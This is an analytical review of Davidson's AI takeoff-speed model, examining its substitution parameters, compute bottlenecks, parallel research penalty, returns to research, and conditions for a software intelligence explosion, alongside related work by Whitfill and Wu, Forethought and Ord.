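Doubling the work on every task doubles output, whatever the value of ρ. The parameter matters when some tasks get much more work than others. The table gives the output when half the tasks get 100 units of work and the other half get one.

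| ρ | σ | Output | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | infinite | 50.5 | Extra work on one task fully replaces missing work on another |
| close to 0 | 1 | 10 | The Cobb-Douglas case, a standard formula in economics |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 3.3 | Davidson's best guess |
| −1.25 | 0.44 | 1.7 | A tighter bottleneck |
| minus infinity | 0 | 1 | The scarcest task alone sets output |

The second column is the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). With ρ at −0.5, σ is 1/1.5, or about 0.67. Economists like this scale because they can observe σ in how buyers respond to prices. If one input becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, firms use about σ% more of it relative to the other. Inputs are complements if σ is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1.

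The same formula gives the range of gains from partial automation. Start with one unit of human work on every task, so that output is 1, and let AI take over a share *x* of the tasks. The people who did them move to the remaining tasks, each of which now gets 1/(1 − x) units. AI has to do at least that much on each of its tasks, since otherwise it would not be worth handing them over. If it does exactly that much, every task gets 1/(1 − x) units and output is also 1/(1 − x), which is the minimum.

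For the maximum, suppose AI does unlimited work on its tasks. A huge number raised to a negative power is almost zero, so those tasks drop out of the average and only the human ones remain:

maximum output = ((1 − x) × (1/(1 − x))^ρ)^(1/ρ) = 1/(1 − x)^(1 + 1/(−ρ))

At ρ = −0.5 the exponent is 3, so the maximum is the cube of the minimum. At ρ = −1.25, which one critic used while also changing two other inputs, the exponent is 1.8.

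| Share of tasks automated | Minimum, any ρ | Maximum at ρ = −0.5 | Maximum at ρ = −1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.95 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 2 | 8 | 3.5 |
| 75% | 4 | 64 | 12 |
| 90% | 10 | 1,000 | 63 |

The more AI labour is available, the closer output gets to the top of this range. With half the tasks automated and ρ at −0.5, output is 4.6 times the original if AI does ten times as much per task as people do, and 6.6 times if it does 100 times as much. Davidson expects output to be near the top of the range for AI research, because companies will be willing to spend a lot on running AI that speeds up their own progress.

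The minimum gain is the same for every ρ, however tight the bottlenecks between tasks, because it comes entirely from people moving to the tasks that remain. The short calculation that reproduces the model's 2.5-fold speed-up also uses this minimum, setting the speed of progress at one divided by the share of tasks left to people. So a critic who makes ρ much more negative removes only the extra gain from abundant AI labour. This is probably a large part of why ρ ranks only sixth.

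### Baumol effects and the choice against Cobb-Douglas

A commenter asked Davidson whether he had considered Baumol effects, and guessed that a simpler model without them would noticeably overestimate takeoff speed. The economist William Baumol observed that when productivity soars in some activities, the ones that don't improve take up a growing share of spending and slow overall growth. Davidson replied that the CES function already has this property. For example, if AI increased the supply of therapy a hundredfold, the price would fall and the value of the therapy industry would rise by much less than a hundredfold.

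In the example above, the tasks that AI performs make up half the total and start with half the income. Once AI does 100 times as much work on each of these tasks as people do on each of the others, their share of income falls to only about 9%, if pay reflects what each task adds to output.

The commenter also asked how much choosing CES over Cobb-Douglas had changed the results. Davidson said it made takeoff slower. Automating half the tasks and doing 100 times as much work on them raises output 20-fold under Cobb-Douglas, compared with 6.6-fold under CES with ρ = −0.5. With 10,000 times as much work, output rises 200-fold under Cobb-Douglas and 7.8-fold under CES, because output has no ceiling under Cobb-Douglas.

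*Takeoff speeds report* explains automation first with Cobb-Douglas and then adds bottlenecks. In the Cobb-Douglas version, AI's contribution to the growth of software research is the share of tasks it has automated times the growth rate of effective compute. If effective compute grows at 100% a year and human effort at 25%, AI becomes the larger source of growth once it has automated 25% of the tasks. The threshold is also about 25% for hardware research, but about 45% for total spending on chips. Davidson guessed in a footnote that bottlenecks would raise the software threshold to around 35%, and left a note asking a colleague to check.

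On his best-guess difficulty curve, going from 25% to 35% of tasks takes about 0.6 orders of magnitude more compute, or roughly a year of progress at the speed that human investment alone would sustain. The bottleneck between tasks therefore slows takeoff in his model, and replacing CES with Cobb-Douglas would make takeoff shorter.

Davidson conceded more on unemployment. The model assumes that people move to other tasks as soon as AI takes over their old ones. He thought this was reasonable for coding assistants, which speed up part of a job, but wrong for AI that replaces an entire occupation such as truck driving. He expected the error to be larger in the wider economy than in AI research, where he doubted that AI would eliminate whole jobs one at a time.

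This concession matters more than one about Baumol effects would have, because the guaranteed minimum depends on people moving to tasks that haven't been automated. If nobody moves, each human task keeps its single unit of work. At ρ = −0.5, automating half the tasks then multiplies output by between 1 and 4, rather than the original 2 to 8, and automating 75% multiplies it by between 1 and 16, rather than 4 to 64. Real research teams would be somewhere between full reallocation and none. A software engineer with a good coding assistant can spend the afternoon on experiment design, but may be worse at it than the colleague who already does it.

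### Equipment and experiments

A second bottleneck comes from the tasks that Davidson reserves for physical capital or, in software research, for computing power to run experiments. He measures that computing power in physical FLOP, without adjusting for better algorithms, so software progress alone doesn't ease the bottleneck.

Davidson gives capital a share of 0.5 in goods and services and 0.3 in hardware research. The 0.3 comes from data on research in general, where labour receives between 65% and 90% of spending, depending on how one classifies certain costs. For the 0.5, he treats all of labour's half of world income as pay for cognitive work. He admits that this overstates the share of cognitive work in the world economy, but says he cares more about the semiconductor industry, which determines how many chips the world can buy.

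The model doesn't represent physical labour separately. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* points out that Davidson in effect represents a shortage of robots by giving capital a larger share. The reviewer thought Davidson should explain this much earlier, since a reader looking for robotics in the model won't find it.

These inputs put a ceiling on output even with unlimited AGI. If capital has a share *a* and the same kind of formula applies, the ceiling is:

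ceiling = (1/a)^(1/(−ρ))

The ρ here is a separate setting for how well cognitive work replaces capital. Davidson guessed ceilings of about six for world output and 100 for hardware research, but a footnote in the full report gives about four for world output. With a capital share of 0.5, a ceiling of four corresponds to ρ = −0.5 and a ceiling of six to about −0.39. The two figures for world output may come from slightly different settings.

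For hardware research, a ceiling of 100 with a capital share of 0.3 implies a ρ of about −0.26. If Davidson had used −0.5 there as well, the ceiling would have been 11. The ceiling is therefore very sensitive to modest changes in ρ, which nobody has measured well.

He described his evidence for these bottlenecks as only weakly relevant. When the commenter asked about the production function, he explained why he treated research and the economy differently with a thought experiment in which the smartest minds are uploaded and billions of copies run at 100 times human speed. It seemed to him that they could speed up research enormously, but couldn't increase the supply of goods and services nearly as much with today's technology. This is a decent argument for a higher ceiling in research than in the economy, but it gives no particular reason to choose 100 and six.

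The weakness of the evidence affects the three-year estimate less than one might expect, because research is well below its ceiling for most of takeoff. Suppose AI has automated 75% of the cognitive tasks in hardware research and is so abundant that total cognitive work has risen 64-fold. Research then goes about 11 times as fast with a ceiling of 100, and about seven times as fast with a ceiling of 11. If cognitive work has risen only fourfold, research goes about 2.5 times as fast with the higher ceiling and about 2.4 times as fast with the lower one.

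The ceilings also apply only while capital stays fixed. In the model, a richer economy reinvests and builds more capital, but general technology improves along a path set in advance, so capital takes many decades to start doubling every year. Davidson called this unrealistically long. He expected that billions of AGIs would much sooner design factories that could copy themselves within a year. If he is right, the economy would grow faster after AGI than it does in the simulation, but the time between 20% and 100% automation would change little.

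### Tasks that don't exist yet

The production functions cover a fixed list of tasks from 2020, but economies add new kinds of work as they grow. The commenter guessed that the industrial revolution had automated 70% or more of the tasks in the pre-industrial economy, and worried that Davidson's reasoning would lead to false conclusions if applied to that period. Davidson agreed with the historical point but didn't think it undermined his report.

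The main difference, as the commenter had already noted, is that industrial machines did not automate the work of inventing further machines. The strongest feedback in Davidson's model comes from AI doing AI research, and nothing like it happened in 1850. Still, the comparison shows that people can have valuable work to do even after most of today's tasks are automated.

That possibility is a problem for the end of the simulation, where growth becomes explosive because AI can do everything. If people have meanwhile moved into important new work that AI can't do, automating 100% of the 2020 list isn't full automation. For anyone who expects this, Davidson suggested making ρ more negative, so that automated tasks lose importance faster, and choosing a training requirement for AGI high enough to cover the new tasks.

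The critic who had examined the difficulty curve thought these adjustments would break the model. The training requirement would no longer describe a fixed list of tasks. It would depend on what work exists when AGI arrives, and therefore on the arrival date, which the model is supposed to predict. The user would need to forecast the future economy before entering any inputs. The critic also saw no reason to expect the equations to describe the economy correctly once the inputs meant something new. One might be able to check this in a simple model, but this one has dozens of interacting parameters. The critic concluded that people who expect important new tasks should say the model doesn't apply to their case, rather than change the inputs to try to make it fit.

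The formula supports part of this criticism. Making ρ more negative lowers the gains from partial automation, but it doesn't preserve any work for people. As *x* approaches 100%, the maximum and the minimum both still go to infinity at every negative ρ. If new tasks keep appearing, *x* stays below 100%. If people always had a tenth of the work, unlimited AI could raise output at most 1,000-fold at ρ = −0.5 and 63-fold at ρ = −1.25, before any limits from capital.

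The objection has more force against the model's long takeoffs, of ten years or more, and against its forecasts for economic growth. The critic accepted that if AGI comes soon and takeoff is fast, the tasks of the time will probably resemble those of the early 2020s. Three years is a short time for a new profession to grow large enough to hold back the world economy, or for one to grow inside AI research, though that field changes faster.

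New tasks could also speed up takeoff. The reviewer expected AI to do cognitive work that people have never been able to do, well before it could do everything people can. This work would add to output, and perhaps to research, during takeoff. The reviewer asked Davidson how hard it would be to include it in the model. The adjustments he suggested cover only new tasks that favour people.

### Whether more researchers can replace experiments

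The least certain of these bottlenecks is the one in software research, where AI could speed up its own development without waiting for new factories. Davidson argues in his summary that once AGI exists, software progress would more likely than not keep accelerating by itself for several orders of magnitude. He lists the need to run expensive experiments and repeat months-long training runs among the things that could prevent this.

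Cognitive work may replace a good deal of computing power, because better researchers can choose experiments more carefully, design them to answer more questions and try ideas at small scale first. But researchers eventually have to test whether an idea works in a large system, and that requires chips no matter how skilled they are.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure which effect is stronger. They combined research compute *K* and labour *L* into one quantity of research effort, F(K, L), using a CES function with elasticity σ. The quality of algorithms, *A*, then improves at the rate

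dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

where θ sets the general productivity of research, φ describes whether improvements get easier or harder to find as algorithms get better, and λ is the penalty for doing research in parallel. They asked what would happen if AI could fully replace researchers while the amount of computing power stayed fixed.

If σ is below 1, research effort has an upper limit, however many AI researchers there are. Progress can then explode only if φ is above 1, which means proportional improvements get easier to find as algorithms get better. Whitfill and Wu considered this fairly implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then also set off an explosion. If σ is above 1, it's enough for φ + λ to be above 1, which they thought possible. If σ is exactly 1, the condition is φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1, where γ is the weight of compute in research.

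The estimate of σ was based on how AI companies had responded to prices. Wages rose between 2014 and 2024 while computation became much cheaper. A company minimizing the cost of a given amount of research will shift from people to computers as this happens, and σ determines how far. Plotting the logarithm of compute per employee against the logarithm of the wage relative to the price of compute should give a line with slope σ.

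Whitfill and Wu's data covered OpenAI from 2016, DeepMind from 2014, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all through 2024. There were 27 observations, each of one company in one year, though the stated ranges add up to 25. Headcounts came from the data company PitchBook and didn't separate researchers from other staff. Wages came from financial statements where possible, and otherwise from job postings, salary websites and similar sources. The price of compute came from rental rates for the chips each company was probably using.

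The weakest data series is the one for research compute. The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024. Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company in every year.

They fitted two versions of the model:

| Version | Inputs to research | Estimated σ | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Labour and total research compute | 2.58 | 0.34 |
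| Frontier experiments | Labour and the number of near-frontier experiments | −0.10 | 0.18 |

In the baseline version, labour and compute are strong substitutes. The second version accounts for experiments needing more compute as the leading models grow. It divides a company's research compute by the compute in its training runs to get the number of experiments the company can run at close to full scale. This version gives an elasticity of substitution of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would make labour and experiments perfect complements, so adding researchers without adding experiments would contribute nothing. Estimating the errors by repeated simulation roughly doubled them, to 0.66 and 0.42, which isn't enough to reconcile the two results.

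The disagreement comes from what counts as the price of an experiment. A unit of computation became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies used so much more of it that labour's share of research costs fell, as one would expect if computation and labour were substitutes. But training runs grew faster than computation got cheaper, so the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. If that is the relevant price, the same fall in labour's share suggests that they are complements.

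It isn't obvious which version to prefer. Whitfill and Wu noted that the baseline has relatively better data. They also pointed out that if the baseline were correct, adding training compute to the equation shouldn't change the estimate, but doing so changed it completely. Their robustness checks, including one that left out 2024 in case AI was already doing some of the research, gave similar results within each version.

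The fixed ratio of one third is a serious problem for the second estimate because it makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by assumption. Whitfill and Wu acknowledged this and warned that the estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Training compute also appears on both sides of the equation. Once it cancels, the estimate depends only on how headcount changed with relative prices at a given level of training compute, and it contains no independent information about how many experiments anyone ran.

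The baseline has a milder form of the same problem, because it estimates research compute by dividing training compute by three. Companies had many reasons besides cheaper chips to train larger models after 2014. If some of that growth came from investors' enthusiasm, the method counts it as substitution and overestimates σ. A yearly record of each laboratory's spending on experiments would be more useful than further work on these 27 observations.

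### The elasticity that takeoff requires

The condition that σ be at least 1 applies to an explosion after full automation with a fixed stock of chips. The three-year estimate covers an earlier period, when AI does part of the work, and can hold even with a lower elasticity. The table shows how much software research speeds up when cognitive work increases but computing power for experiments stays the same. It weights the two inputs equally for illustration.

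| σ between labour and experiments | Cognitive work ×2 | Cognitive work ×4 | Cognitive work ×64 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 23 | unlimited |
| 1 | 1.4 | 2 | 8 | unlimited |
| 0.67 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4 |
| 0.44 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first column hardly changes between an elasticity (σ) of 2.58 and one of 0.44. While AI is only doubling the amount of cognitive work, the dispute about substitution matters little unless σ is close to zero. It matters more later, as AI labour becomes abundant.

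The speed-up can be called intact if research still goes at least 1/(1 − x) times as fast, as in the short calculation that reproduces the factor of 2.5. With half the tasks automated, research has to double its speed. This requires a σ between labour and experiments of about 0.6 if AI labour is abundant enough to bring cognitive work to its maximum at ρ = −0.5. With 75% automated, research has to quadruple its speed, and the required σ is about 0.75. At 90% it's a little over 0.8, and it approaches 1 as the automated share approaches 100%. With less AI labour, the required σ is higher in each case.

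An elasticity of 1 or more would preserve the full speed-up from partial automation, and values down to about 0.7 would preserve most of it until late in takeoff. At around 0.4, software research would gain less than a factor of two from any amount of AI labour, and near zero it would gain nothing. Whitfill and Wu's estimates fall on either side of this range, so they neither confirm nor refute Davidson's assumption.

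These thresholds assume fixed computing power, but in Davidson's model it grows throughout takeoff. After wake-up, world spending on AI chips and the computation each dollar buys both double about every three years at first, so a three-year takeoff would bring roughly four times as much physical compute. If total research compute limits experiments, this growth eases the bottleneck considerably, even at a low σ.

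If the limit is the number of near-frontier experiments, the growth helps much less, because the largest training runs grow too, and at first much faster than the stock of chips. Unless laboratories increased their research compute just as fast, they could run fewer full-scale experiments each year, just when the model has AI speeding up software research. Researchers could compensate by learning more from small experiments, and if AI were better at that than people, they would learn more from each unit of compute. Whitfill and Wu include a term in their equations for how well small experiments predict large ones, but they assume this term stays constant.

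## Testing the penalty for parallel research and the returns to research

A research team that grows tenfold rarely makes ten times as much progress, even with ample computing power, because some newcomers repeat their colleagues' work and everyone spends more time coordinating. Davidson's model represents this effect with the parallel research penalty, λ. A separate parameter, the returns to research r, reflects how much harder ideas get to find as researchers use up the easy ones. In the Open Philanthropy summary, Davidson ranks the parallel penalty third and the returns to software research fourth among the inputs that most affect takeoff speed, both above the substitution parameter.

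### Crowding and the search for harder ideas

The model raises each year's research input to the power λ:

effective research in a year = (research input)^λ

At λ = 1 there is no penalty. The table shows how many times faster research goes when its workforce suddenly grows.

| Growth in research labour | λ = 1 | λ = 0.7 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ×2 | 2 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| ×10 | 10 | 5 | 3.2 |
| ×100 | 100 | 25 | 10 |
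| ×1,000 | 1,000 | 126 | 32 |

The penalty applies only to people working at the same time, so spreading the same work over more years reduces it. At λ = 0.7, ten people working for a decade achieve twice as much as 100 people working for one year.

Real surges in research also bring in people who are new to the subject. *Takeoff speeds report* cites the Covid-19 pandemic, when the number of papers about the disease grew almost a hundredfold between January and June 2020. Davidson took this as a sign that scientists are willing to change fields, but he doubted that the newcomers contributed nearly as much as the existing experts.

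Effective research adds up from year to year, and the level of technology depends on the total:

efficiency ∝ (cumulative effective research)^r

Each doubling of the total therefore doubles efficiency r times. Davidson's r is 5.2 for hardware, so each doubling of FLOP per dollar takes about 14% more research than the one before. His r for software is 1.25, so each doubling of efficiency takes about 74% more. After ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold improvement, the next one takes almost four times as much research as the first in hardware and 256 times as much in software.

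The two effects also differ in how long they last. If a laboratory hires ten times as many people for a year and then lets them go, the crowding ends when they leave, but the easy ideas they found can't be found again. For this reason, Davidson warns in a footnote that the immediate boost from automating research fades as researchers use up ideas faster. If the effective FLOP gap is wide, the immediate boost may considerably overstate the speed of research over the whole takeoff. The simulation accounts for this fading, but a quick calculation of how much AI speeds up research doesn't.

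### How Davidson fitted the returns

Davidson estimated r by dividing the growth rate of the technology by the growth rate of cumulative research input. For hardware, he compared FLOP per dollar with inflation-adjusted spending on semiconductor research.

| Period | Implied r | Growth of FLOP per dollar | Growth of cumulative spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–2008 | 7.1 | 61% | 8.5% |
| 2008–2018 | 4.3 | 23% | 5.4% |
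| 1970–2018 | 6.7 | 53% | 7.9% |
| 2006–2022, graphics chips only | 5.2 | 28% | 5.4% |

Davidson used the figure for graphics chips, which AI developers mostly use. The earlier periods allow a rough check of the method. If r had stayed at its 1970–2008 value of 7.1, slower spending growth after 2008 would have cut growth in FLOP per dollar from 61% to 38%. It actually fell to 23%, so the model explains a little over half of the slowdown. Davidson allows for some further deterioration by making r fall towards zero as chips approach physical limits.

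The estimate also depends on which research counts. Davidson included all semiconductor research, which totaled about $80 billion in 2022. Research spending on chips designed for AI has probably grown faster, which would mean lower returns to research for the same progress. But this narrower category is much smaller, so investors could expand it further.

The software estimate rests on weaker data. Davidson took research input from the economist Tamay Besiroglu's estimates, which are based on the number of people publishing in three areas of machine learning. From 2012 to 2020, input grew by 20% a year in computer vision, 36% in language processing and 42% in work on graphs (networks of connected points). For output, he used an OpenAI analysis of image recognition, in which the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 16 months, meaning efficiency grew by 52% a year. Dividing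 52% by the 20% for computer vision gives an r of about 2.5.

He then halved this to 1.25, following the Bio Anchors report in assuming that progress towards AGI is slower than progress on a popular benchmark. Researchers get quick feedback on image recognition, and people tend to measure progress in the areas where it is fastest. Davidson also mentioned, as a reason against halving, that some new algorithms save more compute in large training runs than in small ones. Kokotajlo preferred 2.5 because it fit the data better. According to *Takeoff speeds report*, using 2.5 would bring AGI forward by about three years and also shorten takeoff.

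Halving the figure was a judgement about which measurement to trust, and the result is also sensitive to the input data. If the number of researchers relevant to AGI had grown at 36% a year, as in language processing, the same method would give an r of about 1.4 before halving and 0.7 after. Davidson suspected that research input grew more slowly than any of the three growth figures, partly because an author of a paper isn't necessarily a full-time researcher. Slower growth would raise r again. In the Monte Carlo analysis, he let r range from 0.8 to 5.

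### When software progress sustains itself

These uncertainties matter a great deal once AI does all the software research. Suppose the stock of chips stays fixed. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research input grows in proportion to the efficiency of software, *S*. The formula for efficiency gives its rate of improvement:

dS/dt ∝ S^(1 − 1/r) × (research input)^λ

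Replacing research input with *S* and dividing by *S* gives the proportional growth rate:

growth rate of S ∝ S^(λ − 1/r)

Software progress therefore speeds up only if λ is greater than 1/r. Since φ = 1 − 1/r, this is the same as the condition φ + λ > 1, which Whitfill and Wu used for the case in which labour can easily replace compute.

At r = 1.25, 1/r is 0.8, so progress accelerates without a penalty for parallel research but slows at λ = 0.7. However, Davidson calculated 1.25 from cumulative input without this penalty, so combining it with λ = 0.7 is questionable.

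Suppose research input has grown steadily at a rate n for a long time. Cumulative effective research has then grown at λ × n, and software at r × λ × n. Historical growth rates of software and research input therefore determine only the product r × λ. If that product is 1.25, r is 1.25 at λ = 1, about 1.79 at λ = 0.7 and 2.5 at λ = 0.5. A lower λ requires a higher r, because otherwise the model would predict less progress than occurred.

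| λ | r | Treatment of r | Growth rate after a thousandfold improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | Fitted without a penalty | 4 times the starting rate |
| 0.7 | 1.25 | Left unchanged | half |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | Left unchanged | one eighth |
| 0.7 | 1.79 | Refitted | 2.6 times |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | Refitted | 2 times |

With refitted returns, software progress accelerates at every λ in the table. The condition λ > 1/r is the same as r × λ > 1, so it depends only on whether software has improved faster than research input has grown. In Davidson's adjusted figures it has, but only narrowly, at about 26% a year against 20%. The margin would have been wide if he hadn't halved the software figure, but software would have fallen behind if research input had grown at 36%.

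Davidson estimated about a 65% chance of a temporary "software-only singularity", a period in which AI improves software faster and faster while running on roughly the same chips. Another researcher, using a similar equation, estimated about 50%. Neither figure looks unreasonable, since the historical margin is narrow and rests on a contested adjustment.

### Fast progress without acceleration

Software could still improve very quickly after AGI even if it doesn't pass this test. Davidson assumed that 20,000 good researchers currently double software efficiency every two years, or 40,000 years of work per doubling. He guessed that a doubling would take 100 times as much work by the time of AGI, or four million years. He supposed that developers train AGI with 1e32 FLOP over four months, use a tenth of that computing power to run it for software research, and need 1e16 operations per second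 for each copy. This gives 100 million AI researchers, enough to do the four million years of work in about two weeks.

The estimate leaves out the penalty for crowding. Suppose the human workforce has also grown a hundredfold by then, to two million, and still doubles software every two years. The AI researchers then increase research labour 50-fold. At λ = 0.7, research goes about 15 times as fast and the first doubling takes seven weeks. At λ = 0.5, the first doubling takes between three and four months.

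If r stays at 1.25, later doublings take longer, but only slightly at first. If the first doubling takes seven weeks at λ = 0.7, ten doublings would take just under two years. A thousandfold gain in that time would be extraordinary even without acceleration, but it would require experiments and training runs to keep pace.

Hardware research makes the feedback stronger. If AI does software and hardware research, and its labour grows with both software efficiency and FLOP per dollar, progress accelerates when λ × (software r + hardware r) is above 1. With Davidson's returns of 1.25 and 5.2, this product is about 4.5 at λ = 0.7 and 3.2 at λ = 0.5. The calculation leaves out factories, equipment and physical limits, all of which slow hardware progress. Still, rejecting the software-only singularity doesn't show that the combined feedback in the simulation fades out.

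The three-year estimate ends at full automation, before most of this happens. During takeoff, λ matters mainly because a value below 1 reduces the gain from partial automation. In the short calculation that reproduces the simulation's 2.5-fold speed-up, progress is 1/x times as fast as without automation when people still do a share *x* of the tasks. A penalty for crowding changes this factor to (1/x)^λ. The last 80% of the gap is then crossed 2.5 times as fast as without automation at λ = 1, twice as fast at λ = 0.7 and 1.7 times as fast at λ = 0.5. Dividing the simulation's 12 years without automation by these factors gives takeoffs of about five, six and seven years.

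This calculation is rougher than the simulation because it leaves out the extra output from abundant AI labour and applies the penalty to every source of progress, including spending. But it shows that the gain from moving people to the remaining tasks depends on λ, even though that gain doesn't depend on the substitution parameter.

### Changing the penalty alone

The effect of changing λ in the model depends on whether r changes with it. The instructions for the code of Epoch AI's *Full Takeoff Model* describe a sensitivity analysis that changes one parameter at a time and keeps the others at their best guesses. They don't mention adjusting r when λ changes. If the code doesn't adjust it, a run with a lower λ both assumes more crowding and implies that past research should have produced less progress than it did.

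Judging by the published medians, the simulation may nevertheless stay close to the historical pace. Ten years before full automation, software efficiency doubles every 2.9 years. If research input grows 20% a year and r is 1.25, the doubling time would be 2.8 years with no penalty and about four years with λ = 0.7. This is weak evidence, because the median combines runs with many different values of r and λ.

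Comparing software growth in the years before AI does much research is a more reliable check. Davidson expects human investment alone to double software efficiency about every 2.2 years after wake-up. If lowering λ to 0.7 lengthens this to about 3.2 years, the code has left r unchanged. The user should then raise r in proportion (to 1.79 in this example), and do the same for hardware. Otherwise, the run will overstate how much crowding among researchers lengthens takeoff.

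λ still matters after refitting. For example, λ = 1 with r = 1.25 and λ = 0.5 with r = 2.5 fit the same history, and both give the same future progress as long as research input keeps growing at its old rate. But if AI suddenly increases research labour tenfold, progress becomes ten times faster with the first pair of values and about three times faster with the second.

*Takeoff speeds report* notes that a lower λ also means faster growth in spending takes longer to have its full effect. In the model's equations, the adjustment takes 1/λ times as long as without a penalty. Davidson says hardware research takes roughly eight years to get about halfway to its new growth rate. That would become about 11 years at λ = 0.7 and 16 at λ = 0.5.

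So takeoff depends on λ when research effort changes suddenly, and steady historical growth provides the least evidence about that situation. A better estimate would have to come from past sudden changes, such as wartime programmes, and even those involved human researchers rather than AIs.

### Whether AI copies would crowd each other

A penalty that fits human teams might not apply to AI researchers. Copies of an AI system could share results and working notes almost immediately, and a coordinator could divide work among them in far more detail than a manager can among people. Davidson also expects AI researchers to think faster than humans and spend less time on sleep, leisure and education.

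Speed is the clearest advantage. Suppose a laboratory has 100 times its present research labour. At λ = 0.7, running 100 copies for every current researcher multiplies progress by 25. Running ten copies at ten times human speed multiplies it by 50, because the penalty for parallel research doesn't apply to the extra speed. The model includes a separate allowance for advantages such as faster thinking, so a user who raises λ for this reason may count the same advantage twice. Fast researchers would also spend more of their time waiting for experiments.

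On the other hand, copies of one system may have similar ideas. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a field has 100 promising ideas and each researcher picks one at random. Ten researchers will try about 9.6 different ideas and 100 researchers about 63, so ten times as many researchers make 6.6 times as much progress, a λ of about 0.8. If copies of an AI system consider only the same 20 ideas, ten copies will try about eight and 100 will try almost all 20. Progress then rises only 2.5-fold, a λ of about 0.4. If a coordinator gives each copy a different idea from the full 100, progress rises tenfold and λ is 1.

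AI systems doing research could therefore face a lighter or heavier penalty than human researchers. Developers could make these systems less alike by using different models or instructions, but this works only if the systems then come up with different ideas.

Another objection is that the number of researchers may be the wrong measure. One critic of later work that builds on the same equations doubted that making AI more capable is equivalent to running more copies in parallel. Data on human researchers are almost no guide to researchers who are much more capable than any person, and such systems might make advances in a month that no number of people could make in that time. This is a good reason to distrust any fixed λ for the period after AGI. It matters less for the interval that Davidson measures, because for most of that time AI still can't do some of the tasks that human researchers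 can.

### The dispute over semi-endogenous growth

The critics discussed so far mostly accept the form of the equation, but a commenter on Davidson's January 2023 post questioned whether it deserved much trust. The equation comes from semi-endogenous growth theory, in which steady progress requires growing research effort. The commenter thought economists had found very little evidence for endogenous growth theory, and had the impression that the same was true of the semi-endogenous version. They also doubted the assumption of exponential population growth, and argued that a model with so little support gives only very weak evidence about the future.

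Davidson agreed that these equations were very important to his results but thought that the criticisms in the papers the commenter had cited didn't apply to the theory behind them. One paper criticised the older endogenous theory, which, unlike the semi-endogenous version, predicts that a permanent change in policy can permanently raise the growth rate. The other cited evidence such as rapid growth in several Asian economies and differences in productivity between countries. Davidson replied that the theory is about progress at the technological frontier, while the Asian economies were catching up with it. The theory could even help explain the growth slowdown in rich countries that the second paper mentioned, because the number of researchers had been growing more slowly.

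Davidson also defended the approach as a correction to simple trend extrapolation. The fitted model predicts the historical rate of progress if research input keeps growing at its historical rate, but it predicts faster progress if investment or AI speeds up that growth, which simple extrapolation does not account for. He accepted that someone might reasonably distrust any method that predicts technology from research spending, and said that the wide ranges for r in the Monte Carlo analysis were meant to reflect this risk.

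Davidson's reply answers the two papers well but provides little positive evidence for the theory. In *Takeoff speeds report*, he calls the theory the best available, but says he means that it broadly fits the data and has no obvious serious flaws, not that it is well confirmed. The hardware data support this modest description, since the fitted relationship explains only part of the slowdown after 2008.

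The worry about population growth matters less for Davidson's model. Its growth in research comes first from investment and then from AI, so it doesn't need the human population to keep growing exponentially. The model's weak point is how far it extrapolates. Cumulative spending on hardware research has typically grown by 5% to 9% a year, while late in takeoff AI could multiply research labour many times over within a few years. The equation may describe the slower growth reasonably well and still be wrong about the faster growth. A sudden increase could produce more or less progress than the fitted curve predicts, and past data don't show which.

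### How later work treats the same feedback

The research organisation Forethought continued this approach in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, which divides the question into three parts: how much automation speeds up software progress at first, whether progress then accelerates, and how far software can improve before it reaches fundamental limits. The paper's *r* already includes the parallel penalty, so progress accelerates exactly when *r* is above 1.

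A commenter objected that half of the inputs to one of the paper's central estimates came from asking five employees of AI laboratories to guess. The commenter also saw no justification for the paper's estimate of λ, which measures how quickly returns to parallel work diminish. The paper split the problem more clearly, but data on λ were still scarce.

*Modeling a constant compute automated AI R and D process* makes a related argument. Estimates of how easily labour can replace compute describe what fixed inputs produce in one period. They can't by themselves show whether progress accelerates, because better algorithms may make the same inputs more productive in the next period. For example, if each improvement reduces the compute needed per experiment, a fixed stock of chips will support more experiments over time. Capturing this requires an equation that tracks accumulated progress, like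 the one in Davidson's model.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) examined the equation itself. He writes the difficulty of finding new ideas as β, which corresponds to 1/*r* in Davidson's notation, and reaches the same condition for acceleration. He uses *r* in yet another sense, for the power to which the level of technology is raised. The table compares the three meanings, using Davidson's *r* of 1.25 and λ = 0.7 as an example.

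| Work | What *r* means | Condition for acceleration | Example value of *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's 2023 model | Doublings of efficiency per doubling of cumulative effective research | r × λ > 1 | 1.25 |
| Forethought | The combined effect of crowding and harder ideas | r > 1 | 0.875 |
| Ord | 1 + λ − β | r > 1 | 0.9 |

Entering an *r* of 1.25 from Forethought's paper into the 2023 model along with a λ of 0.7 would therefore count the penalty twice.

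Ord's main argument is about how extreme the acceleration can become. In equations of this kind, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity at a finite date, and he shows that this comes from assuming that the growth of technology depends on a power of its current level. If technology *A* instead improves at a rate proportional to *A* × log(*A*), it grows faster than any exponential but never reaches infinity. He doesn't expect technology to become infinite in either case, but the two equations imply very different speeds before progress meets some limit.

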